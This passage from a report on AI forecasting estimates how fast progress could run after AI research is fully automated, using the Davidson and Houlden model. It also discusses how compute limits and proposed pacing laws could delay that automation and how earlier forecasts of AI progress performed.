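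Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind's recovery as evidence. Its latest Gemini models compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, although its internal models were supposedly weaker. If AI's help with research now decided who led the field, Google DeepMind should have fallen further behind. It may have caught up by other means, such as more chips, which would again suggest that AI labour is only one of several things driving progress.

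### After full automation

Davidson and Houlden estimate how much progress would follow full automation if a company's computing power stopped growing. They start from the scenario in Forethought's interviews, in which 30 fast AI copies replace each researcher. They then run a version of the growth model many times, drawing four inputs at random each time.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
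| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Exponent for adding more AI labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

All values for the distance to the limits are equally likely. The other three inputs follow log-uniform distributions, so the immediate speed-up, for example, is as likely to fall between 2 and 4 as between 16 and 32.

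The inputs are partly guesswork. Estimates of the immediate speed-up ranged from 5-fold, for AI weaker than the definition requires, to 417-fold, for AI that exceeds it. Surveys and a simple economic model gave 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 because earlier AI would already have found some of the easiest improvements. They first estimated r at 1.4, raised it to 4 to account for gains in capability and post-training, then lowered it to 1.2 to account for fixed hardware and worsening returns.

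In the model, r also falls steadily as software approaches its limits. At the median values, r drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to them, so progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

The results are in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace, which includes gains from more computing power. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software, so software has to improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years of progress in one year.

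Varying r shows how much each result depends on acceleration. If r were always exactly 1, software would keep whatever speed the immediate jump gave it. In one year, a 2-fold jump would then bring one year of progress, an 8-fold jump four years, and a 32-fold jump sixteen years. The last column gives the resulting probabilities, assuming the same range for the jump and no limit on software.

| Result | Davidson and Houlden | r fixed at 1 |
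|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years of progress in 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years of progress in 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years of progress in 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The assumed range for the immediate jump alone produces almost the same one-year results. Halving that range, to between 1 and 16, lowers the 60% to 35% and the 17% to zero. Acceleration matters much more for the four-month results. So a forecaster who is unsure whether r is above 1 could still expect several years of progress in the first year, but would have less reason to expect it within months.

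The jump may also be smaller because some of it has already happened. If AI has already made software progress at Anthropic about 2.6 times as fast, an 8-fold total leaves only a further 3-fold gain. Davidson and Houlden's broad conclusion held both in a version where AI speeds up research gradually before full automation and in another that allows time for training new models. But every version lets labour substitute for experiments with an elasticity of one, so the figures would be too high if compute were a stricter bottleneck. Continued growth in computing power would make them too low.

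Their model is less extreme than *AI 2027*, which they estimate implied ten years of progress in 13 months. They give roughly a 20% chance of anything faster.

A superhuman AI researcher is also not yet a superintelligence. Tadepalli points out that the AI Futures Project treats the step from one to the other as more of the same research, while many people who forecast later dates think that step needs data from fields outside AI. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its findings should not change the mind of anyone who expected progress to stall at that step.

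### What could delay all three

Slower growth in computing power would delay full automation, but by less than it would have before AI sped up software progress. Suppose software and training compute each supplied half of earlier progress, and AI has since made software progress 2.6 times faster. Overall progress is then 1.8 times its old pace. If growth in training compute halved, that would fall to 1.55 times, and a date two years away would slip by about four months. If training compute stopped growing, the delay would be about nine months. Both estimates assume that experiments still get the chips they need. Without those chips, software progress would slow too, as would progress after full automation.

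Deliberate pacing could have a larger effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. The law would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

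The waiting period would matter most after full automation. If a company now takes six months to produce a new generation of models, a 90-day wait extends that to at most nine months, and less if other work continues during the wait. If full automation cut the generation time to one month, the same wait would extend it to four. The company could take only four to six such steps a year, however capable the AI became. That would rule out scenarios in which each generation takes much less time than the last.

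A company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counts as "much stronger". Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities may rise within a given period, which would prevent this if regulators could measure capability well enough. They also propose ways to verify that companies and countries comply, since a developer that slows down alone may lose its lead.

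Slower product releases would not necessarily delay automation, because companies use new models in their own research before releasing them to the public. But a rule requiring human approval for each research project would keep a laboratory short of full automation while it was in force.

Most published forecasts leave out decisions to slow AI development. Lifland and colleagues, for example, estimate the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assuming no substantial slowdown. If that chance were 70%, and there were a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay this past 2027, the overall chance would be about 53%.

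### How earlier forecasts have done

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed that by July. AI experts came closer but also expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

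Forecasts based on past rates can be far too low. In March 2025, Todd estimated that if existing trends continued, models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for slightly faster growth than the long-run trend, but within weeks a new model had covered half the distance and she considered her forecast much too conservative.

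Forecasters who expected a sharp acceleration have not done clearly better. *AI 2027* predicted much faster progress for its first year than occurred, and its forecast for the following years has since moved later and then earlier again. Nearly everyone underestimated progress over eighteen months, but the same burst surprised them all, so their errors are closer to one observation than to many.

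Todd's results are most relevant to the period before full automation. They suggest allowing for some acceleration when extrapolating any trend measured before 2025, at least for abilities that benchmarks can measure. They are much less informative about the last tasks to be automated, which are likely to be those that are hard to score, and they don't test how fast progress would be after full automation.

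Company targets also look more credible than sceptics assumed, if we allow for some delay. OpenAI gave itself 29 months to build a true automated AI researcher. The leaders' six-month predictions took between one and three times as long as planned to come true. At that ratio, the automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and January 2033, though nobody has shown that the ratio holds for longer targets.
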